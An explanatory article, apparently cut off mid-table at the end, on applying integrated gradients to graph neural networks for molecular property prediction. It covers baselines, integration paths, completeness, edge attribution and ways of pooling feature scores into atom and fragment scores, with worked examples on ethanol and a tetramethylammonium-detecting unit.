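# Integrated gradients on molecular graphs: baselines, integration paths and completeness

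## What does integrated gradients compute?

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by assigning a score to every number in the network's input. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for that input and the prediction for a chosen reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) brought the method into machine learning in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image networks, language networks and a chemistry network. The underlying integral goes back to a 1974 book on game theory by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and economists have since used it to divide a shared cost among the people who cause it.

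In chemistry, the networks to be explained predict properties of molecules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction*, define the task as learning a function from a representation of a molecule to a property, which may be a class, such as active or inactive against a protein, or a number, such as solubility. Laboratory measurements are slow and expensive, so labelled data are often scarce, and a network can learn to rely on a fragment that just happens to be common among the active compounds in its training data. Scores for individual atoms can help a chemist notice this.

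### From a molecule to a number

A molecular graph has one node for each atom and one edge for each chemical bond. To keep the graph small, modellers usually leave out the hydrogen atoms and record their number as a property of the atom they are bonded to. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues found that giving each hydrogen its own node slowed training roughly tenfold but improved predictions for several quantum-chemical properties.

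Ethanol, CH₃–CH₂–OH, then has three nodes (two carbons and an oxygen) and two edges, both single bonds. A network computes with numbers, so each atom needs a feature vector. The usual device is one-hot coding: a row of slots, one for each possibility, with a 1 in the slot that applies and a 0 in all the others. With three slots for the element and three for the number of attached hydrogens, ethanol looks like this:

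| Atom | C | N | O | 1 H | 2 H | 3 H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ carbon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CH₂ carbon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OH oxygen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bonds are encoded the same way. With slots for single, double, triple and aromatic bonds, each of ethanol's two bonds has the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Real models use longer vectors. In the 2024 thesis, each atom has 79 numbers, 43 of them for the element, and each bond has 10. Most are zeros and ones, but a few, such as the scaled atomic mass, are decimals.

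A graph neural network (GNN) turns these vectors into a prediction in two phases. In the first, message passing, every atom collects information from the atoms bonded to it. Gilmer and colleagues wrote one round of this in a general form that covers many architectures:

mᵥ = Σ M(hᵥ, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of atom v

hᵥ(new) = U(hᵥ, mᵥ)

Here hᵥ is the current vector of atom v, e_vw is the vector of the bond between v and w, and M and U are functions that the network learns in training. After one round, an atom's vector reflects its direct neighbours; after two, it also reflects their neighbours, and so on. In the second phase, the readout combines all the atom vectors into one prediction, for instance by taking their sum, mean or maximum. The result must not depend on the order in which the atoms are listed, and all three operations meet this condition.

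We can work through a simplified version by hand, using only the element slots (C, N, O) of ethanol and letting each atom add its neighbours' vectors to its own. The CH₃ carbon goes from (1, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0). The CH₂ carbon is bonded to the other carbon and the oxygen, so it becomes (2, 0, 1), and the oxygen becomes (1, 0, 1). The two carbons started out identical but now differ because they have different neighbours. A sum readout gives (5, 0, 2). If a final layer weights the carbon entry by −0.1 and the oxygen entry by 0.5, the prediction is −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5. An actual GNN also multiplies by learned matrices at every stage and applies a nonlinear function between them, very often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

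### Where the plain gradient fails

An attribution gives each input feature, atom or bond a score for its share of a model's prediction. In the toy network above, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each input's share is its value times its weight. A trained GNN has no single fixed weight for each input. The closest substitute is the gradient, a list of slopes, one per input, that measure how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. Multiplying each slope by the value of its feature gives an attribution called gradient × input.

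The trouble is that a slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, then stays at 1 with slope 0. Suppose the input is x = 2. The input matters, because the output is 1 and would have been 0 at x = 0. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so gradient × input is zero too. This is called gradient saturation. The function is flat around the input, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the earlier rise in output.

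Saturation is a common condition in trained classifiers. Many end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is p(1 − p) at output p, which is 0.25 for an undecided output of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for a confident 0.99. The gradient of the probability therefore shrinks for exactly the predictions about which the model is most certain. (Some users avoid this particular source of flatness by explaining the score before the sigmoid, but other parts of the network can saturate too.)

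Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, observed the problem on real molecules. They set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand so that each network detects one chemical motif, and gave each network two alternative readouts. One takes the maximum over the atoms, and the other is a smoother "or" that rises to 1 as soon as any atom fits the motif and cannot go higher. The plain gradient and gradient × input both performed well with the maximum but much worse with the capped readout. For one motif, they gave no attribution to any atom on a molecule where IG ranked every motif atom above every other atom. The networks detected the same motifs with either readout, so the comparison isolates the effect of the flat top unusually well, although the networks were built by hand rather than trained.

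### The formula

IG gets around saturation by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input, instead of at the input alone. Let F be the network, x the actual input and x′ the baseline, each a long list of numbers. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor, xᵢ − xᵢ′, is the feature's change in value from baseline to input. A feature with the same value in both therefore has a score of zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

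The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies on the straight line between the baseline x′ and the input x. It is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1, and at α = 0.5 every feature is halfway between its baseline and input values. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the prediction with respect to feature i when all other features are held fixed. Integrating it from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the average slope along the line, because the interval has length 1. The score for feature i is this average slope times the feature's change from its baseline value.

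For the saturating network with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output.

### Why the scores add up

The agreement in the last example holds for any number of features. This property, called completeness, means that all attributions add up to the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the baseline. The proof needs two results from school calculus, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) set it out clearly in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

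The prediction at position α on the line is g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)). This is a function of one variable, however many features the molecule has. It starts at g(0) = F(x′), the prediction for the baseline, and ends at g(1) = F(x), the prediction for the molecule.

Now move a tiny distance dα along the line. Feature i changes by (xᵢ − xᵢ′)dα, and this changes the prediction by that amount times the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ. All the features move at once, so their effects add. This is the chain rule:

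g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating a function's slope recovers its total change:

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα

It remains to put the sum from the chain rule into this integral. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and each distance xᵢ − xᵢ′ is a constant that can move outside its integral. What is left is one term per feature, and each term is the IG formula:

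F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ

The argument assumes that the slopes exist along the line. A ReLU has a kink at zero where its slope is undefined, but the line normally crosses such kinks at isolated points, which contribute nothing to an integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an exception: the function max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two arguments are tied at every point of the line, so the whole path runs along a kink and IG is undefined. A maximum readout can produce the same tie between two equivalent atoms in a symmetrical molecule. Software will still return a number in such cases, but it depends on how the programmers chose to break ties.

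Completeness also determines how to interpret each score. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the size of a score is the amount the feature contributed to the change in the function's value, and its sign shows whether that contribution was an increase or a decrease. If a model predicts 0.9 for a molecule and 0.2 for the baseline, the scores sum to 0.7. If one atom has a score of −0.1, it lowered the prediction by 0.1, and the other atoms raised it by 0.8 in total.

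Sundararajan and colleagues applied this method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given biological target. The network's architecture, from *Molecular Graph Convolutions* (2016) by Kearnes and colleagues, uses features of both single atoms and pairs of atoms. For one active molecule, bonded pairs contributed 46 percent of the prediction and all other pairs −3 percent. In a variant of the network, several atoms received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. These scores looked wrong, but investigating them revealed that they accurately reflected a flaw in the architecture. Atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type all contributed identically, wherever they sat in the molecule.

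### The ancestor: sharing a cost

In the economists' version of the problem, several parties each demand some quantity of a service, a cost function gives the total cost of meeting their demands, and the task is to decide how much each party should pay. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) relate this problem to attribution in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*. Demands correspond to input features, the total cost to the prediction, and the cost shares to the attributions. The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing. The Aumann-Shapley method raises all demands proportionally from zero and charges each party for the marginal cost of its demand along the way. This is the IG formula with x′ = 0, and completeness means that the parties' payments add up to the total cost.

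Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had carried the idea over from costs to changes in general six years before the paper on neural networks. In their example a firm buys goods abroad, and its expenditure is amount × price × exchange rate. From one quarter to the next the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so that expenditure rises from 4 to 90. They first multiply each change by the slope at the final values, and the result is far too large. Working out the straight-line integral for the same figures gives shares that fit:

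| Quantity | From | To | Slope at the end × change | Straight-line integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4 | 5 | 18 | 8.6 |
| Price | 1 | 12 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| Exchange rate | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Total | | | 130.5 | 86 |

The true change is 86. The slope at the endpoint, which missed the whole effect in the saturating network, overstates the change by half here because it calculates each quantity's contribution as though the other two had been at their final values all along.

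### The axioms

Completeness is one of several properties, usually called axioms, by which researchers judge attribution methods. Three others recur throughout the literature:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive a score other than zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input must receive the same attributions, however differently they are built inside.
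- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The plain gradient fails the first axiom, as the saturating network showed. IG satisfies it because when only one feature differs from the baseline, all others score zero, so by completeness that feature receives the entire difference in output. Implementation invariance holds because gradients depend only on the function a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that two rival methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break this axiom. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals both preserve weighted sums. This is useful in chemistry, where people often average the predictions of several networks, because the attributions for the average prediction are the average of the networks' attributions.

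The 2017 paper also claimed that IG and its close relatives, which integrate along other paths, are the only methods that satisfy a short list of such axioms. This is false as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues traced the claim to a theorem about cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, and under these looser conditions the axioms also allow paths that double back, which the original theorem excluded. An extra axiom fixes this by requiring that no feature receive a negative score if the prediction never decreases on the way from baseline to input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved several sound versions of the uniqueness result for IG itself. These theorems are a good reason to take IG seriously as a rule for dividing credit, but a weaker reason to believe any particular set of scores,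 because they all take the baseline as given.

### What the user has to choose

Anyone who applies the formula must settle three things: the baseline, the path and the number of steps.

The choice of baseline can change how IG divides credit between features. Sarpong and Commey use the function F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). In chemical terms, suppose x₁ and x₂ stand for two groups in a molecule and the model predicts activity only when both are present. From the baseline (0, 0), where neither group is present, IG gives each a score of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), where only the first group is present, the scores are 0 and 1. Both results are correct. The first explains activity compared with having neither group, and the second explains the gain from adding the second group to the first. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives a model output near zero and conveys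 a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for an object recognition network. For their molecules they set all atom and pair features to zero, but it is much less obvious that this represents an absence of signal in chemistry.

The path is the sequence of inputs between the baseline and the actual input. IG in the strict sense uses the straight line, but completeness holds for any smooth path with the same two ends. The choice of path changes only how the total is divided among the features. In the x₁x₂ example with baseline (0, 0), suppose x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes. While x₁ rises, x₂ is still 0 and the product stays at 0, so x₁ scores 0. Then x₂ rises with x₁ already at 1, so x₂ scores 1. On the straight line, two features receive equal scores if they play interchangeable roles in the model and have equal values at both ends. However, the points along that line may be unlike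 anything in the training data. The path also determines which parts of the model's behaviour enter the explanation, which is why *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) calls it "not merely an implementation detail".

The number of steps matters because nobody can solve the integral by hand for an ordinary GNN. In practice a computer evaluates the slopes at m evenly spaced points and averages them:

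IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5 percent, but a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. As Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, the user must therefore trade computing time against numerical error. With a single step and a baseline of zeros, the gradient is evaluated only at the input, and the formula reduces to gradient × input.

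## How is the method applied to a molecular graph?

IG needs inputs that can change gradually. The atom and bond features of a molecular graph are numbers, so they can, but its connections cannot, because two atoms are either bonded or not. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) call IG ill-suited to graphs for this reason. Most work on molecules avoids the problem by keeping the connections fixed and changing only the features, so every point on the integration path is the same graph with different feature values.

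### The procedure

Suppose a trained GNN takes a table X with one row of features per atom, a table E with one row per bond, and a list of the atoms each bond joins. With the zero-feature baseline, the integrated gradients calculation has eight steps.

1. Fix the connections. The list of bonded atoms and the network's learned weights stay the same throughout. Random operations that help only in training, such as dropout, must be switched off.
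2. Choose the tensors to interpolate. A tensor is an array of numbers, and the usual candidates are X alone or X and E together. Anything outside the choice keeps its actual values from start to finish.
3. Scale the chosen tensors. Make m copies of the molecule and multiply the tensors in copy k by k/m. With m = 100, the CH₃ carbon of ethanol has the row (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) in copy 50.
4. Run the model on every copy and pick out the one output to explain, such as the probability of the class "active" or the predicted solubility.
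5. Take the gradient of that output with respect to every number in the scaled tensors. The copies do not influence one another, so software can process them as a single batch and get all m gradients from the sum of the m outputs.
6. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
7. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's actual value and its baseline value. With a baseline of zero, this is just the feature's value.
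8. Pool the feature scores into one score per atom.

*kGCN* (Kojima, Ishida and colleagues, 2020) builds this calculation into a toolkit for chemists who do not program. The toolkit uses 100 steps by default and takes one to five seconds per molecule on a graphics processor.

In the toy network for ethanol, every carbon in the final sum counts −0.1 and every oxygen 0.5. The network is linear, so the slopes are the same at every step and averaging doesn't change them. The CH₃ carbon enters the final sum twice, once through its own vector and once through its neighbour's, and scores −0.2. The CH₂ carbon enters three times and scores −0.3, and the oxygen enters twice and scores 1.0. An atom's score therefore includes the effect its features have through other atoms' vectors. The scores add up to the prediction, 0.5, because the prediction with all features at zero is 0.

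### Why atom types cannot stay integers

Scaling only works for features that can take intermediate values. Many chemistry programs store an atom's element or hybridization as an integer code. *MolLedger* (Ji, 2026), for example, describes each atom by nine categorical properties, including atomic number, formal charge and ring membership, and each bond by three. The first layer of a network typically uses such a code as a row number in a table of learned vectors, called embeddings. The table might have carbon in row 6 and nitrogen in row 7, but there is no row 6.5, so the prediction has no gradient with respect to the code.

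If the network instead took the atomic number as an ordinary quantity, there would be a slope, but the scores would make little sense. The path for chlorine would run from 0 to 17 and pass through 6 and 8, the values for carbon and oxygen. The difference in step 7 would be 17 for chlorine and 6 for carbon, so a chlorine atom would score almost three times as much as a carbon atom with the same average slope.

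One-hot coding solves both problems, because no slot passes through the value of another element and every slot that changes does so by exactly 1. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues encode atom and bond types this way in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*. Other features that are real quantities can remain plain numbers. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (Lopes Almeida and Pöhner, 2026) uses 34 features per atom, including ten slots for the element and six for the number of neighbours, but only a single number for the formal charge.

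With one-hot coding and a zero baseline, an empty slot is 0 at both ends of the path, so it always scores zero. For the CH₃ carbon in ethanol, only the slots "C" and "3 H" can receive a nonzero score. The absence of chlorine always scores zero, even if a chlorine atom would have changed the prediction substantially.

The alternative is to look up the embeddings first and interpolate those. Ji does this for a comparison with other methods: the path begins at a graph with the molecule's structure and all atom embeddings at zero, and ends at the actual embeddings. Although this looks like a different method, the atom scores are often identical. Looking up carbon's embedding is the same operation as multiplying carbon's one-hot vector by the embedding table. A one-hot slot with the value α therefore gives α times carbon's embedding, and both versions follow the same line. By the chain rule, the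 slope for the one-hot slot is

∂F/∂x_C = Σ_d W_Cd × ∂F/∂h_d

where W_Cd is entry d of carbon's embedding and h_d is entry d of the vector that the rest of the network receives. The right-hand side is what step 7 and a sum over all embedding entries produce. The two versions differ if the first layer also adds a constant vector, since an atom with empty slots then has that constant as its embedding instead of zero. One-hot scores are also easier to interpret, because they separate the credit for an atom's element from the credit for its hydrogen count, whereas entry 57 of an embedding has no meaning of its own.

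### Atoms, bonds or both

The simplest choice is to interpolate only the atom features. kGCN does this because its architecture has no bond vector to scale. Instead, the network has a table of connections for each bond type, filled with zeros and ones, and each table has its own learned weights. Bonds receive no scores, but they still affect the atom scores because they determine how information travels between atoms.

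Yuan, Szczypiński and Jelfs (2022) also use atom features alone in *Explainable graph neural networks for organic cages*, to predict whether a hollow, cage-shaped molecule will collapse when the solvent is removed. They leave out explicit bond features because they consider the types and valences of the atoms sufficient to imply them. However, each atom's input vector contains the atom's own properties along with sums over its neighbours and second neighbours, weighted by bond order. Part of an atom's score is therefore credit for the properties of atoms up to two bonds away, even before any message passing, which makes a heatmap of the scores less local than it looks.

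A second group of studies interpolates atom and bond features together. In McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, all atom and atom-pair features start at zero, as they did when Sundararajan and colleagues first applied IG to molecules. In the network they took over from that work, even two atoms that are not bonded share a feature vector, which records their distance along the graph. A molecule with 20 atoms has 190 such pairs but only about 20 bonds, so most of the pair scores belong to atoms that are not neighbours. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues and Matuszek and colleagues restrict themselves to actual bonds. In all three cases the slopes come from points at which atom and bond features have the same fraction of their full strength:

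IG for atom feature i = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αX, αE)/∂xᵢ dα

IG for bond feature j = eⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αX, αE)/∂eⱼ dα

Completeness now applies to both sets of scores taken together.

### Turning the bonds themselves on and off

A bond feature describes the type of bond between two atoms. To find out how much the connection itself matters, one can give every edge a weight from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) that multiplies the message passing along it. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2022 comparison, notes that IG can be applied to edges if the GNN supports edge weights.

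The idea of integrating over edges came from research on adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for the few edges or features that an attacker would have to change to make a network misclassify one node, such as a paper in a citation network. An edge can only flip between 0 and 1, so the plain gradient can miss the effect of the whole jump, as it does under saturation. They therefore integrate over the entries of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of connected nodes. For existing edges, the baseline is a matrix of zeros. A missing edge would always score zero against that baseline, so they use a matrix of ones for edges that could be added. On a molecule, a matrix of ones would bond every atom to every other, which is chemically implausible as a baseline.

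The StellarGraph software library's tutorial *Interpreting nodes and edges with saliency maps in GCN* applies the same technique to a citation network of 2,708 papers. The program needs the full adjacency matrix, including the zeros, which has over seven million entries for the citation network but only 900 for a molecule with 30 atoms. The tutorial also removes nodes and edges one at a time, records how the prediction changes, and finds the results "quite consistent" with IG. This check compares two pictures for one paper in the network, so it shows little more than that the code gives plausible results.

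The widely used graph library described in *PyG 2.0* (2025) makes edge weights easy to use. It wraps a GNN so that the model takes the node features and a mask with one number per edge as inputs. The mask starts as all ones and multiplies the messages in every layer, so the model's output can be differentiated with respect to the edges as well as the features. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for a graph of tissue regions. All edge weights are set to α, and an edge's score is the integral, from α = 0 to α = 1, of the output's derivative with respect to that edge's weight. The usual factor in front of the integral is the change in the weight, which is 1 here and can be left out.

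Scaling a bond's features can have a different effect from scaling its weight. In the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues, the message is a product that includes the bond features, so setting them to zero blocks the message. Ji's networks use a common layer called GINEConv, in which the message is ReLU(neighbour's vector + bond's vector). In this layer, the neighbour's information still gets through when the bond vector is zero, but not when the edge weight is zero.

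*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) applies IG to edge weights, with a separate multiplier for each message in each layer, and reports that IG systematically underestimates the importance of information that travels a long way. Suppose a signal reaches the output through L successive messages, and the output equals the product of their multipliers. When every multiplier is α, the slope with respect to each is α^(L−1), which integrates to 1/L as α goes from 0 to 1. A message that carries a signal over a single bond therefore scores 1, while each of four messages in a chain scores ¼, even though removing any one of the four would stop the signal. The four scores still add up to 1, so checking completeness does not detect the problem.

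The same work points out that removing edges changes how many neighbours each node has, which may itself affect the network's prediction. In an extreme case, a layer averages over neighbours by dividing by the sum of the edge weights, so scaling all weights by the same α cancels out. The prediction then stays constant along the path and jumps only at α = 0, where no neighbours are left. The edge scores add up to zero, even if removing all the bonds would change the prediction considerably.

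### A nitrogen with four carbons

The effect of these choices can be worked out exactly for a small unit taken from one of the hand-set networks of Matuszek and colleagues. It detects a nitrogen with single bonds to four carbons, as in the tetramethylammonium ion:

u = ReLU(c₁nb₁ + c₂nb₂ + c₃nb₃ + c₄nb₄ − 3)

Here n is the "nitrogen" feature of the central atom, cᵢ is the "carbon" feature of neighbour i, and bᵢ is the "single bond" feature of the bond between them. All nine features are 1, so the output is 4 − 3 = 1. With only three carbon neighbours, the output would be 0.

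Suppose first that atoms and bonds are scaled together. Each product becomes α³, and the unit computes ReLU(4α³ − 3). This is zero until α³ reaches ¾, at α ≈ 0.909, and all the slopes are zero up to that point as well. From there on, the slope with respect to n is the sum of the four products cᵢbᵢ, or 4α². The nitrogen's score is the integral of 4α² from 0.909 to 1:

(4/3) × (1 − ¾) = 1/3

The slope for one carbon is nbᵢ = α², a quarter of the nitrogen's slope, so each carbon scores 1/12. Each bond also scores 1/12, because bonds and carbons play the same role in the product. The total for the nitrogen, the four carbons and the four bonds is 1/3 + 4/12 + 4/12 = 1.

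If we hold the bonds at 1 and scale only the atoms, the unit computes ReLU(4α² − 3), which becomes positive at α ≈ 0.866. Above that point, the nitrogen's slope is 4α, so its score is 2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/2. Each carbon's slope is α, so its score is 1/8. The total is again 1.

In another variant, the atoms stay at 1 and only the bonds move, so the unit computes ReLU(4α − 3) and each bond scores ¼. The last variant moves one atom at a time and holds everything else at its actual value. When one carbon moves, the unit computes ReLU(3 + α − 3) = α, and the carbon scores 1. The nitrogen also scores 1. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) calls this variant conditional IG and applies it to the building units of porous crystals, but its paths start from the average vector for the type of building unit instead of zero.

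| What moves from 0 to 1 | Nitrogen | Each carbon | Each bond | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms and bonds together | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1 |
| Atoms only | 1/2 | 1/8 | held at 1 | 1 |
| Bonds only | held at 1 | held at 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| One atom at a time | 1 | 1 | held at 1 | 5 |

All four rows correctly describe the same unit. The nitrogen scores four times as much as a carbon when the atoms move together, because it takes part in all four products. All five atoms score the same when they move one at a time, because the unit shuts off if any one of them is missing. The last row is more useful to a chemist who wants to know what a single substitution would do, while the other rows show how one prediction is divided among the atoms and bonds.

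Scores from separate runs should not be added together. In the table, the scores from the atoms-only run sum to the full output of 1, and so do the scores from the bonds-only run, so adding both sets would give 2. GSNN, a Python package for graph-structured networks, computes node scores and edge scores independently, each with its own mask. It also lets users vary only selected elements and hold the others at 1, with a warning that completeness then no longer holds. The scores then add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with only the selected elements at zero, rather than the difference from the all-zero baseline. Similarly, each conditional score in the table's last row equals the effect of removing one atom.

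### From feature scores to atom scores

The procedure gives one score per feature, but a heatmap needs one per atom. The standard rule for atom features is to add the scores, as in kGCN, where an atom's importance is the sum of the IG values of all its features. This preserves completeness because it only groups terms of the same total. The sum also equals the score of a mask on the atom, which is a single number that multiplies all the atom's features and runs from 0 to 1.

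Bond scores need a rule of their own if the result is to be a picture of atoms. McCloskey and colleagues give half of each pair's score to each of its two atoms:

score of atom i = aᵢ + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ/2

where aᵢ is the summed score of the atom's own features and eᵢⱼ the score of the pair of atoms i and j. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues adopted the same split for bonds, as did *Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021), because the known right answers in their tests were sets of atoms. Halving keeps the total intact. Matuszek and colleagues instead give an atom the full score of every bond it has when an explanation method produces only bond scores. This counts each bond twice, which makes no difference to the ranking of the atoms but doubles the sum.

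For the nitrogen unit, the half-and-half rule happens to make the first three rows of the table agree. With atoms and bonds scaled together, the nitrogen has 1/3 and receives half of each of its four bond scores, 4 × 1/24 = 1/6, for a total of 1/2. Each carbon has 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8. These are the atoms-only scores, and splitting the bonds-only scores gives the same result. Dropping the bond scores, as Matuszek and colleagues do in their evaluation of IG, would leave the atoms with a total of 2/3.

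The agreement depends on the symmetry of that unit. It fails in the toy network for ethanol if each message is multiplied by an edge weight and the weights are scaled along with the atoms. Each message is then the product of an atom feature and an edge weight, and integrated gradients splits the credit equally between them. An atom's contribution to its own vector involves no bond, so the atom gets all the credit for it.

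| Part of ethanol | Atoms only | Atoms and bonds | Atoms and bonds, after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH₃ carbon | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| CH₂ carbon | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| OH oxygen | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C–C bond | held at 1 | −0.1 | |
| C–O bond | held at 1 | 0.2 | |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With atom features only, the CH₂ carbon lowers the prediction more than the CH₃ carbon. Splitting each bond's score equally between its two atoms reverses this order. The C–O bond has a positive score mainly because it carries the oxygen's message, and half of that score goes to the carbon. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the axioms don't require it, and here it attributes part of the oxygen's effect to the carbon.

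### Signs, scaling and fragments

Some studies discard the sign of the scores. Matuszek and colleagues add up the absolute values of an atom's 110 feature scores, which suits their task of finding the atoms of a motif. For a property such as solubility, this would hide the most useful information, namely which atoms raise the prediction and which lower it. Ethanol's atoms would score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 instead of −0.2, −0.3 and 1.0. The carbons would appear to raise the prediction slightly, and the scores would add up to 1.5 for a prediction of 0.5. Absolute values can also inflate a single atom's importance. If an atom's element feature scores 0.3 and its hydrogen count −0.3, the atom has no net effect but an importance of 0.6.

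Rescaling can also lose information. *GLAMOUR* (2021), a study of large molecules such as sugar chains, keeps only positive weights and divides each node's weight by the largest one. The most important node then always scores 1, even if the prediction barely differs from the baseline prediction. McCloskey and colleagues divide each score by the total so that the scores add up to 1. If the prediction for a molecule is lower than the prediction for its baseline, the total is negative, and dividing by it reverses every sign. The rescaling in the study of porous crystals is harmless. Its network was trained on standardized values, so the study multiplies the scores by the standard deviation of the measured property to return them to physical units.

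Chemists often think in groups of atoms, so the atom scores may be pooled further. Yuan and colleagues add up the scores within each of a cage's two kinds of component to see which kind promotes the cage's collapse. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner tested how much the pooling rule matters at this level. They cut molecules into fragments at bonds that chemists know how to make, and trained networks to predict the inhibition of BACE, an enzyme studied as a target for Alzheimer's drugs. They then checked how often the fragment with the highest IG score contained a group known to be important for binding. A fragment chosen at random would contain such a group 19.1 percent of the time.

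Summing the signed atom scores gave a hit rate of 39.9 percent on the 148 test molecules, and summing their absolute values gave 42.6 percent. Dividing the sum by the number of atoms in the fragment, so that large fragments have no advantage, lowered the rate to as little as 22.3 percent. The network and the atom scores were the same each time. Much of the variation comes from cancellation, because 52 percent of the fragments contained both positive and negative atom scores. On average, the signed sum retained 73 percent of the total magnitude of a fragment's atom scores, but only 43 percent for six-atom fragments.

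These figures do not establish which pooling rule is right. A signed sum measures how much the fragment as a whole moved the prediction, so positive and negative atom scores should cancel. A sum of absolute values measures the total size of the atom scores, regardless of sign. Lopes Almeida and Pöhner avoid the choice by making each fragment a single node before training and summing its atoms' features to form the node's feature vector. IG then scores fragments directly. However, the network may be unable to distinguish two fragments that have the same atoms in a different arrangement, and the hit rate on BACE, 27.7 percent, is within the range that the various pooling rules produced.

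## What does a molecule with all features at zero stand for?

With every feature at zero, ethanol becomes three atoms in a row with no other information. Each atom's element slots are all 0, so it has no element, and no real molecule matches this description. The zero-feature baseline still keeps the number of atoms and which of them share a bond, unlike an empty graph, which has no atoms.

Many molecules have the same skeleton. Ethanol (CH₃–CH₂–OH), propane (CH₃–CH₂–CH₃) and dimethyl ether (CH₃–O–CH₃) all consist of three heavy atoms in a row, so IG explains all three predictions against the same baseline. Acetaldehyde (CH₃–CH=O) shares that baseline only if the bond features are also set to zero. If they keep their actual values, its baseline still contains a double bond, and the network may make a different prediction for it.

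How much structure the baseline keeps also depends on where the network stores the bonds. The architecture from *Molecular Graph Convolutions* stores them in its atom-pair features instead of a separate list, so the baseline sets them to zero too. If the network processes all pairs, the baseline keeps only the number of atoms. Butane (four carbons in a row) and isobutane (three carbons attached to a fourth) then have the same baseline, although they would have different ones in a GNN with a fixed list of bonds.

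Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use a baseline similar to the zero-feature one, which they call a null graph. It keeps the molecule's connections but assigns every atom and bond to an "unspecified" category. If this category has its own slot in the one-hot code, the baseline isn't all zeros. That slot falls from 1 to 0 along the path and receives its own score, which counts toward the atom's total.

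### What zero means for each feature

An atom's feature vector usually mixes several kinds of numbers, and zero means something different for each.

| Kind of feature | Meaning of zero | Which atoms can receive a score for it |
|---|---|---|
| Element, one-hot | No element at all | Every atom, for its own element |
| Formal charge, as a number | Neutral | Charged atoms only |
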